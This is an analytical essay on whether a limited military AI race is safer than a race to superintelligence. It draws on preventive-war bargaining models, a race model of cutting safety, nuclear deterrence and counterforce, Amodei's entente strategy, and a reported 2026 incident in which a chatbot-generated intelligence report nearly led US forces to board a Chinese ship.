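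The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 3 because arriving first may not bring a monopoly. An AI fifteen steps ahead of its competitors might give its owner a monopoly when an AI one step ahead would not, but a large lead is hard to keep. AI companies generally rate a 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can stop the best-resourced state spies.

With these numbers, however, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on the claims that racing provokes the rival to race and that deterrence and cooperation can discourage racing. Their conclusion is weaker than Katzke and Futerman's, but it rests on less extreme assumptions. If AGI would not bring a monopoly, even a race to AGI looks more like the limited race, in which leads are small and losers survive.

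In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman observe that the dominant American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China need not include a race to superintelligence. That policy could allow a limited race, but the paper focuses on superintelligence and does little to test whether a limited race would be safe.

### When does a loss of power lead to war?

An attack by rivals on a superintelligence project would be a case of preventive war, which the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes from pre-emption. A state starts a preventive war because it wants to fight now rather than later, when it expects conditions to be worse, whereas a state that pre-empts does not want war but feels it has no choice.

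In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two rational states would fight a preventive war, given that war is costly and some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. He answered that the rising state cannot commit itself to keep the bargain, because once it is stronger it can demand more and its rival will have to agree. The declining state may therefore fear the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. In 1914 Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

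A finite version of Fearon's model shows how much power a state must lose before war makes sense. Suppose two states dispute some islands and the sea lanes around them, and that holding all of them for one year is worth 1. The states can divide them this year and in each of $N$ later years, or fight, with the winner holding everything for all the remaining years. The declining state would win a war with probability $p$ now, but only $q$ from next year on. Fighting at either time does it harm worth $c$.

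By attacking now, the declining state can expect $p(N + 1) - c$. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state dictates terms, and offers only as much as the other could get by fighting, which is $qN - c$. So attacking pays when

$$p(N + 1) - c > 1 + qN - c,$$

which simplifies to

$$N(p - q) > 1 - p.$$

The cost of war, $c$, cancels out when the declining state compares fighting now with waiting, because it bears that cost either way. Fighting now imposes the cost directly, while waiting lets the rising state use the threat of it to force a worse bargain.

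Suppose a state has an even chance of winning now ($p = 0.5$), with ten later years at stake. If its chance will fall to 0.47, attacking brings $5.5 - c$ and waiting can bring as much as $5.7 - c$, so a peaceful bargain is possible. If its chance will fall to 0.10, waiting brings at most $2 - c$, so the state attacks. It attacks whenever its chance will fall by more than five percentage points.

To prevent an attack, the rising state has to give up $p + N(p - q)$ of this year's prize. That is 80% of the prize even when the other state's chance of winning falls only from 0.5 to 0.47. If the chance falls to 0.10 in one step, the rising state would have to give up four and a half times the prize, which is impossible. But if the same fall happens in ten yearly steps of four points, the rising state can prevent an attack each year by giving up 90% of the prize in the first year and less each year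 after that. This is the best formal support for the view that gradual competition is safer than a leap.

The exact threshold deserves little trust, because it depends on assuming that both states know the odds, value later years as much as this one, and judge gambles by their average result, and that the rising state makes all the offers. It also depends heavily on the number of later years at stake. With 50, a fall of just over one point is enough to cause war.

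The formula also holds only if the declining state's later threat to fight is credible, which requires the cost of war, $c$, to be no more than $qN$. If war costs more than that, the rising state can take everything next year, and the declining state has to choose between $p(N + 1) - c$ from fighting now and at most 1 from waiting. In the example, the declining state won't attack if the cost is above 4.5, however far its power is going to fall. That threshold is equivalent to four and a half years of control over some islands, and nuclear war would cost vastly more.

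But $c$ is a cost relative to the stakes. If the loser would forfeit its independence, as under a strategic monopoly, even an enormous cost might seem bearable by comparison. A limited prize and a surviving nuclear deterrent therefore do more for stability together than either does alone. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before superintelligence and argues that these commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war.

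The cost of war matters in a different way to Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In this version the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a share $d$ of everything in dispute and both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

$$p - q > \frac{d}{1 - d}.$$

If war destroys a fifth of the value, the fall has to exceed 25 points to cause war. A fall to 0.47 then does not cause war, but a fall to 0.10 still does. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough. Real bargaining probably lies between the two models, since neither side makes all the offers. In both models, the danger comes from a large, rapid loss of power.

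Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that the fear of decline behind such wars was enough by itself to cause the First World War, because German leaders at first seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear did make them more willing to risk war.

### Cutting safety to win

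Even a race that never leads to war tempts its participants to spend less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this temptation in a race whose winner builds a transformative AI.

Each of $n$ teams has a random level of skill between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ stands for enmity. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and when $e$ is 0, it is as good as the team's own success.

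Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also costs it $\epsilon/n$, because it has one chance in $n$ of winning and would then face the extra risk. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

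or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams and $\mu = 1$, maximum enmity produces a 50% chance of disaster, and halving the enmity removes the risk. Since enmity measures how much it hurts to lose, this supports the idea that a race for a limited prize is safer. But with five teams, the chance of disaster is 60% even at half enmity.

Knowledge undoes it too. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with $\mu = 1$:

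| What teams know about skill | Losing is as bad as disaster ($e = 1$) | Losing is half as bad ($e = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 56% |
| Each team knows everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has less room for caution. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because seeing what the other side is doing may calm fears of a sudden attack, but in this model it also makes both sides more careless.

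The model also assumes that any accident is a disaster for everyone. Most accidents in a limited race would be smaller, but not necessarily rarer. If the harm to a team from an accident is $h$ instead of 1, the same reasoning gives $s = \mu h/(en)$. Moving from superintelligence to ordinary weapons lowers $e$, because losing is less harmful, but it also lowers $h$. If both halve, the teams take the same risks as before. The V-22 Osprey's managers cut their tests when little more than a schedule was at stake. Limiting the prize may therefore do more to make accidents survivable than to prevent them.

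### Where the argument is weakest

Small advances can still be dangerous if they add up. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts of power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay. If war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute, Powell's threshold for preventive war is a fall of 25 percentage points in a state's chance of winning. A fall of four points in one year is far below that. But a patient state that foresees ten such years will compare its chances now with its chances at the end, and a fall of 40 points is well above the threshold. A long series of improvements to drones, sensors and planning software might look like such a decline to the side that keeps falling behind.

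Slow decline could also end badly for the loser without a war. Powell recounts a later model of Fearon's, in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. As long as small concessions change the balance only slightly, the weaker side always prefers one more concession to fighting, so peace holds in the model while that side gives up one piece after another. The second premise, that the loser survives, can therefore be true even if the loser gives up a great deal.

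The leader has its own reason to fight. If rivals can counter each advance, its lead is temporary and it expects to be weaker later. The premise that was supposed to keep the race stable therefore creates a motive for war. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning now and expects its rival to draw level next year. With ten later years at stake, the formula gives $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, more than the 0.4 needed, so the leader does better by attacking. Powell's version is more reassuring, because the leader holds back if war would destroy more than about 9% of the value in dispute.

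Mateusz (2025), in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States would have only a short time to secure a lead short of a monopoly against China, and no obvious way to do it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when each was building up a nuclear arsenal. Mateusz thinks a likelier result is a long stand-off with proxy wars, like the Cold War. This past restraint supports the view that leaders resist the temptation to attack, but a stand-off can still be dangerous. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

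Rivals also need to see an advance before they can counter it. In Fearon's account of the lead-up to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about how good the Japanese army had become. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to dare attack. Japan could not correct them, because they would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia stop it.

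Military AI has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A satellite can count drones but cannot show how well their software works. A navy that has found a way to blind its rival's radar cannot demonstrate it without giving the rival a chance to fix the weakness. Superintelligence projects may be easier to spot. Katzke and Futerman expect them to stand out because of their enormous datacentres, whereas the military and civilian uses of ordinary AI are nearly indistinguishable. If they are right, the fourth premise holds better for the race to superintelligence than for the limited race it was meant to defend.

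Finally, a rival may fear that a small lead will turn into a large one. The $q$ in the preventive-war formula is only a forecast. Suppose the state in the earlier example, with an even chance of winning now and ten later years at stake, expects a harmless fall to 0.47 but suspects that its rival's new AI might start improving itself, which would push its chance down to 0.10. If the losses from war are small enough for the formula to apply, attacking becomes the better choice once the state puts the probability of such self-improvement at a little over 5%.

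A rising state that understood this would have a reason to limit itself. Fearon points out that it may gain by giving up some of its new strength, if that prevents an attack. For the same reason, European powers that won territory in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader might similarly accept a cap on its computing power. A promise alone never to use its military AI for automated research would not reassure its rivals, because they could not enforce it once the leader had pulled far enough ahead.

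## How much superiority is possible without superintelligence, and would nuclear deterrence survive it?

The safety of a limited race depends on the loser keeping its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. While a country can still destroy some of its enemy's cities after losing every battle, the enemy gains little by marching on its capital. If AI well short of superintelligence could take that ability away, the limited race would offer much the same advantage as the race to superintelligence, and rivals would have the same reasons to fear it.

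Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that North Korea's small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, even though it has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, a country in that position would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon compares wars between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it has fewer drones.

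To escape the auction, an attacker has to destroy the other side's weapons, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot the weapons down in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, examined all three options in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and discussed their reasoning on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think AI could make each option easier but probably won't make any of them reliable.

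### Arsenals were already becoming easier to destroy

The threat to nuclear arsenals is older than today's AI. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that better aim and sensors were making it harder for states to protect their nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. States guard against it by burying missiles in hardened silos, hiding them, or building many of them.

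The first method has lost most of its value. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, according to International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article. By 2017 the chance was about 90%, because submarine navigation and missile guidance had improved.

Suppose an attacker fires at 200 silos, and each shot succeeds or fails independently. With one warhead per silo, about 182 silos would have survived in 1985, and about 20 would survive now. Two warheads per silo would leave two silos on average, with a 13% chance of leaving none. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82% but require 600 warheads. In practice, the shots may not be independent, because a single software error could spoil many of them at once.

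Lieber and Press concluded that a treaty cutting only nuclear weapons would leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy, while the conventional missiles, sensors and cyber tools that threaten those targets keep improving. They expected the strongest powers to remain able to protect their arsenals and weaker ones to struggle. The sceptics mostly accept that silos are vulnerable but disagree with them about mobile weapons.

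### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so hunters mostly have to listen for them. Only low-pitched sound carries far, the sea distorts it, and modern submarines make very little noise. According to Winter-Levy, submarines sometimes collide because they cannot detect each other.

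AI might help find submarines by combining signals that mean little separately. Sonar could pick up a faint sound, a magnetic sensor could detect the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite could spot the slight wake at the surface. Underwater drones could then investigate. This doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require an enormous number of drones and sensors, some of them in waters that the enemy patrols. Today's underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances.

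The defender can jam or sabotage the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their missile submarines near home, behind their own sensors. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans ever became transparent, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

The attacker also has to find every boat at once. If six are at sea, a 95% chance of sinking all six requires a better than 99% chance of sinking each one. A single surviving boat could carry as many as 200 warheads.

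Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to International Security. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviets were slow to adapt. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at trailing them, but thinks it never came close to a disarming strike.

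Ordinary AI would be more useful for finding mobile missiles. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, which move at night or under cloud and hide in tunnels or beneath nets. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures that could train software to recognize them. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, so it doesn't need the truck's exact position.

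That area grows with the time since the last sighting. A truck that can drive at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 60 km after an hour, an area of roughly 11,300 square km. If software cut the delay to ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 314 square km, 36 times smaller. The defender can enlarge the area by using faster trucks, since doubling the speed quadruples it. Cheap decoy trucks and nets over roads would also help, and in a crisis the defender could shoot down the satellites.

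All of these countermeasures could work for a state whose AI is well behind. AI may even help the side that hides more than the side that seeks. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that AI will be good at deception and could act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also thinks combining all the necessary sensor data may be too hard for any computer, a stronger claim than Winter-Levy is willing to make.

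### Missile defence and attacks on command

Missile defence is at an even greater disadvantage. A long-range missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defender may not know where it will come from, and each warhead can travel with decoys that cost less than the interceptors. According to 80,000 Hours, the US government has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. A defence that destroyed 90% of 300 warheads would still let 30 through.

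AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals have a strong incentive to falsify. They can make a missile test misleading when they know American sensors are watching. A working shield would also take years to build, and rivals would see it being built and have time to find ways round it. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a claimed range of thousands of miles. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

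A cyberattack on nuclear command is harder to assess because outsiders don't know how vulnerable the networks are. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a company whose new model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a workforce might well find flaws that people have missed.

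Even with AI, a cyberattack would have trouble reaching systems with no connection to outside networks, and the attacker could not rehearse on the real target, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Even if an attack stopped a government from giving orders, its forces might still retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after judging that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack could probably do no more than delay a response while the attacker hunted for launchers and submarines with other weapons.

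Together these obstacles make a reliable disarming strike unlikely with limited AI. It is less clear whether a very large lead would overcome them. Mitre and a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, list five problems that AGI poses for national security. The first is "wonder weapons", decisive weapons that emerge suddenly and give the first country to get them a large advantage. Fearon considers such weapons too unlikely to justify an arms race, even if AI becomes superintelligent. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of arguments about money and priorities. Fearon also complains that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy is any use, including racing.

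Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also doubts that the deterrent would hold against what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that such an AI might find ways to track submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or blind early-warning satellites, and that only a comparably powerful AI could defend against it.

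This last claim is the main point of disagreement. If nets, decoys and faster trucks are enough, a country can keep its nuclear deterrent even if it falls well behind in AI. The sceptics have the better evidence for present and near-future systems, because the countermeasures they cite already exist. Both sides can only guess whether those countermeasures would work against a superintelligence.

Speed also matters. Winter-Levy compares how fast a lead in AI turns into military capability with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the capability develops even slightly faster than the state can adapt, a dangerous period opens. A rival can see someone filling an ocean with sensors, but it may not notice the kind of improvement that limited AI brings, such as an intelligence agency becoming much better at reading satellite images it already had.

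### Is destroying 90% of an arsenal worth anything?

So far the test has been whether an attacker could destroy every enemy weapon, but American planners have long seen value in destroying even some of them. Their policy of damage limitation aims to destroy as many as possible if war comes, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists reply that no leader would start a war expecting to lose two cities, so the difference has little practical value and pursuing damage limitation only alarms the other side.

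The earlier threshold for striking first in a crisis is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Suppose a country would lose two cities in the first case and twenty in the second. A leader who counts cities gets a threshold of 2/20, or 10%, while one who considers losing two cities 90% as bad as losing twenty gets 90%. The same AI, with the same effect on missiles, could therefore make one government much readier to strike first and barely affect another, and a rival would have to guess which kind it was facing.

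An improvement in first-strike capability can make a crisis more dangerous even if it falls far short of making a disarming strike possible. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, but accepts that better first-strike prospects could increase each side's fear that the other will strike first.

Countermeasures have their own risks. A missile truck that drives faster to avoid detection by satellites is more likely to crash. A government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers launch on their own authority. Deterrence could survive these changes but become more accident-prone and expensive.

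### What a better army can win

A country could gain a large military advantage even without being able to neutralize its opponents' nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia. Better AI could decide wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or over land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Fearon suggests that the most important military effects may come from using AI to make a country's arms industry radically more efficient than anyone else's. A country would also fight much better, at least in the short run, if it could remove enemy software from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, though it is unclear whether this is realistic.

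Massed drones are the most visible form of this edge. Amodei imagines millions or billions of them, coordinated by powerful AI, as a possibly unbeatable army. The war in Ukraine suggests that drones would change the military balance more slowly. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how both sides there have answered drones with jammers and simple netting, and argues that any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. A drone army would need constant replacements, so its strength would depend on factories as well as software. Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground where sensors can find them.

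Nuclear deterrence may also work poorly against drones. Amodei doubts that a government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one that might conquer it. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed several long-range bombers, part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The attack hardly affected Russia's ability to retaliate, but it showed that a non-nuclear state with cheap drones can hit nuclear forces without triggering the response it should fear under deterrence theory.

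Winning battles is also easier than getting what one wants from them. In 1940 Germany beat France with a clever plan, but French and British generals could have encircled the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. Weisiger uses the case to argue that AI might find the best gamble available without making it any less risky. A competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time.

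Technology has helped countries much less in governing a defeated country than in defeating it. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan, but after 20 years of fighting it left and the Taliban returned to power. Better propaganda might not help either, because people may resist a message more if they suspect that a foreign AI wrote it.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, warns that AI could make the stronger side overconfident. Lindsay argues that AI can fill in missing information but people still have to choose the goals, and that leaders who expect too much of the technology may stumble into long wars that it fails to win for them. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by the 2040s near zero, which is hard to reconcile with recent progress, but the warning about overconfidence does not depend on that forecast.

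### The entente strategy

Amodei's 2024 "entente" strategy is the best-known plan for using AI superiority politically. *The Hopium Wars* quotes its central passage. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off if they "give up competing with democracies" than if they fought a superior enemy. Amodei hoped that the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

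The main reason for the strategy is fear that an autocracy will have the most powerful AI. Amodei thinks that such an autocracy could repress its own people almost without limit and perhaps dominate everyone else, and that democracies can respond only by matching and outclassing it. If the nuclear deterrent might fail, relying on it alone is reckless. Someone who shares these fears could accept most of the objections to the strategy and still prefer it to falling behind an autocracy.

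Tegmark objects that the strategy would start a suicide race with China. China would have reason to join in, because it would read that a hostile coalition intends to cut off its chips, surpass its armed forces and isolate it until it gives up. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, attacks the plan's moral picture, in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, as shockingly simplistic. Even someone who thinks the Chinese government is far more repressive than the American one can doubt that Washington would use such superiority only for defence.

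A second objection is that the lead would not last. Amodei largely agrees, and expects export controls to delay China by no more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own chips. In the later essay, the lead is a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully, which is a more modest aim than an "eternal 1991". *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that by June 2026 Amodei also wanted governments to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. Tests and delays at home would use up part of the buffer, so the coalition would need to know how much was left.

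The third problem is power at home. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, and a drone army removes that safeguard. Amodei's greatest fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people use them without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei's proposed rule is to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. The rule clearly excludes mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda. It doesn't clearly rule out autonomous weapons, but Amodei wants closer oversight of them, perhaps by courts or legislatures. The rule is sensible, but a government that believes it has two years to defeat a rival will be tempted to postpone the oversight.

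The lead would be short, and this is the most damaging objection to the strategy because even its author concedes it. If superiority lasts only a few years, the coalition has to win something lasting in that time.

### What did the American nuclear monopoly buy?

The United States has had a temporary lead of this kind before. From August 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could not have answered a nuclear attack in kind.

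Historians can clearly attribute few political gains to the monopoly. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that would have let it keep its bombs until the system was working, and Moscow refused. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It also supplied western Berlin by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade. The monopoly may have reassured western Europeans and made Stalin more careful, but it did not make him give up any vital interest.

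Part of the reason was moral and political. Winter-Levy notes that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that they did not want to start another war. They also lacked the means. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the stockpile held only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but concluded that this alone would not force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe.

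American restraint therefore shows only that leaders can hold back when an attack would be terrible and inconclusive. Nobody knows what they would have done with a weapon they expected to bring a quick and complete victory.

The monopoly fits the other two objections better. Stalin set up a crash programme within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, and spies at Los Alamos helped it. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test came the next month. Washington responded by deciding to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union soon followed.

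An AI lead could give more or less leverage than the early American nuclear monopoly did. Software can be copied much faster than a bomb can be built, which would help the leader use its advantage but also help rivals steal it. Today's likely rivals also have nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked during the monopoly. The United States could not coerce the Soviet Union even then, so the precedent gives little reason to think that a lead in drones and planning software would be enough to coerce China.

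### Too small to satisfy, too large to be safe

Military superiority that leaves China's nuclear deterrent intact might protect Taiwan or deter a smaller war. But it would not make Beijing stop competing, because a nuclear power can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it considers vital, and Beijing certainly considers its political system vital. People who want a lasting victory will therefore be drawn to missile defence and submarine tracking, which could threaten the deterrent itself.

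An edge large enough to threaten the deterrent might satisfy those seeking superiority for a while. But it would recreate the conditions in which a declining state would rather fight now than wait until it is weaker. The weaker side would build more warheads, disperse them and prepare to launch sooner, and it might attack the AI programme behind the threat. Fear of a disarming strike can provoke an attack even when such a strike is impossible. How large an edge is dangerous therefore depends on what a frightened government thinks the AI can do, and that government may greatly overestimate it.

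A state could gain some military superiority without threatening a rival's nuclear deterrent, but how much depends on the rival. Russia has thousands of warheads and can lose many of them without losing its deterrent. China had at least 600 in 2025, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, and is quickly adding more. North Korea has perhaps 50, so it could see a sensor network as preparation for a disarming strike even if the same network hardly worried Russia.

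A military would also find it hard to pursue conventional superiority without threatening its enemy's nuclear forces. Lieber and Press observed that the sensors and precision weapons of modern conventional war are also the basis of counterforce. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would want AI to find Chinese missile trucks before the trucks fired at ships and airfields. One of those missiles, the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Software that found the trucks to prevent conventional strikes would also have located them for a strike on China's nuclear weapons, and Chinese commanders could not know which the Americans intended.

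A state could reduce the danger by putting more effort into protecting its own forces than into finding its rival's. It could harden its command networks against AI, spread out its aircraft and missiles, and use drones to make an invasion costly. If Fearon is right to expect that AI will favour defenders, this would also be an effective use of military resources. For the United States, it would mean accepting that the rival keeps its submarines, its mobile missiles and its ability to destroy American cities, which falls far short of the superiority that the entente strategy promised.

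## How can a crisis escalate while humans are still in charge?

A state that concentrated on protecting its own forces and kept an officer in charge of every weapon could still end up in a war it didn't intend. Officers have limited time to decide, and they rely on the reports they receive and on guesses about the other side's intentions. AI can shorten that time, distort the reports and make the guesses less accurate, even if it never fires a weapon. None of this requires superintelligence, so limiting the race does not remove the danger.

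### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. The error came from a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

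The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about some intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

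Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed Americans were preparing to board, and two sources said military planes were already in the air, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked more closely at the report only at that point. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

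A human check did stop the operation, but very late, and it is unclear what prompted it. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The two may differ little, since a former official described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that the ship's destination is also unknown and that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

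The account depends entirely on anonymous sources, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgment. A boarding might have led only to an embarrassing search. Intelligence agencies made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

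It is now easier for a guess to look like a finding. People are less likely to question a polished report in the usual format than a hesitant note from an analyst. Every officer who then approved a step towards boarding the ship relied on the same unchecked answer, so requiring more approvals would not have added any evidence.

Such errors may happen again. One source told CNN that similar ones had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and several veteran officials said that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. In April 2026 the CIA said it had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement and would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Oversight has grown more slowly. The Pentagon office for the responsible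 use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### Less time to doubt

The officials who stopped the boarding had time for a second look, which they might not have had in a faster crisis. If one side uses AI to find and hit targets sooner, its rival has to decide sooner or risk losing its forces before it has decided what to do with them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, fear of losing a conventional war too quickly could also push a government towards launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack or delegating the decision to launch. People in a hurry rely more on quick intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and less on slow, deliberate reasoning.

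A second look at an alarm is important because when attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 1,000, then over 100,000 such days the system would correctly detect 99 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 9% chance of a real attack.

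If a second, independent system of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 91%. If the second system stays silent, the chance falls back to about 1 in 1,000. A leader with time to check both systems is therefore in a far better position than one who can check only one.

In a crisis the chance of an attack might already be 1%, and the first alarm would raise it to 50%. Suppose a leader would strike first at anything above 20%, as in the earlier example, where the state expects to destroy most of its enemy's missiles. That leader would wait after the same alarm on an ordinary day but attack in the crisis. If a second warning system had stayed silent, the chance would have fallen back to 1%.

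This assumes that the two systems make independent mistakes. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers have to use simulated ones. Two programs trained on similar simulations could mistake the same unusual sunrise for a missile launch, so their agreement would be weak evidence of an attack.

### Signals that nobody sent

Governments in a crisis also communicate through what their forces do. In October 1962, Soviet ships on their way to Cuba stopped or turned back rather than challenge the American blockade, and President Kennedy's advisers took this as a sign that Moscow did not want a fight at sea. They could draw that conclusion because they assumed someone in Moscow had given the order.

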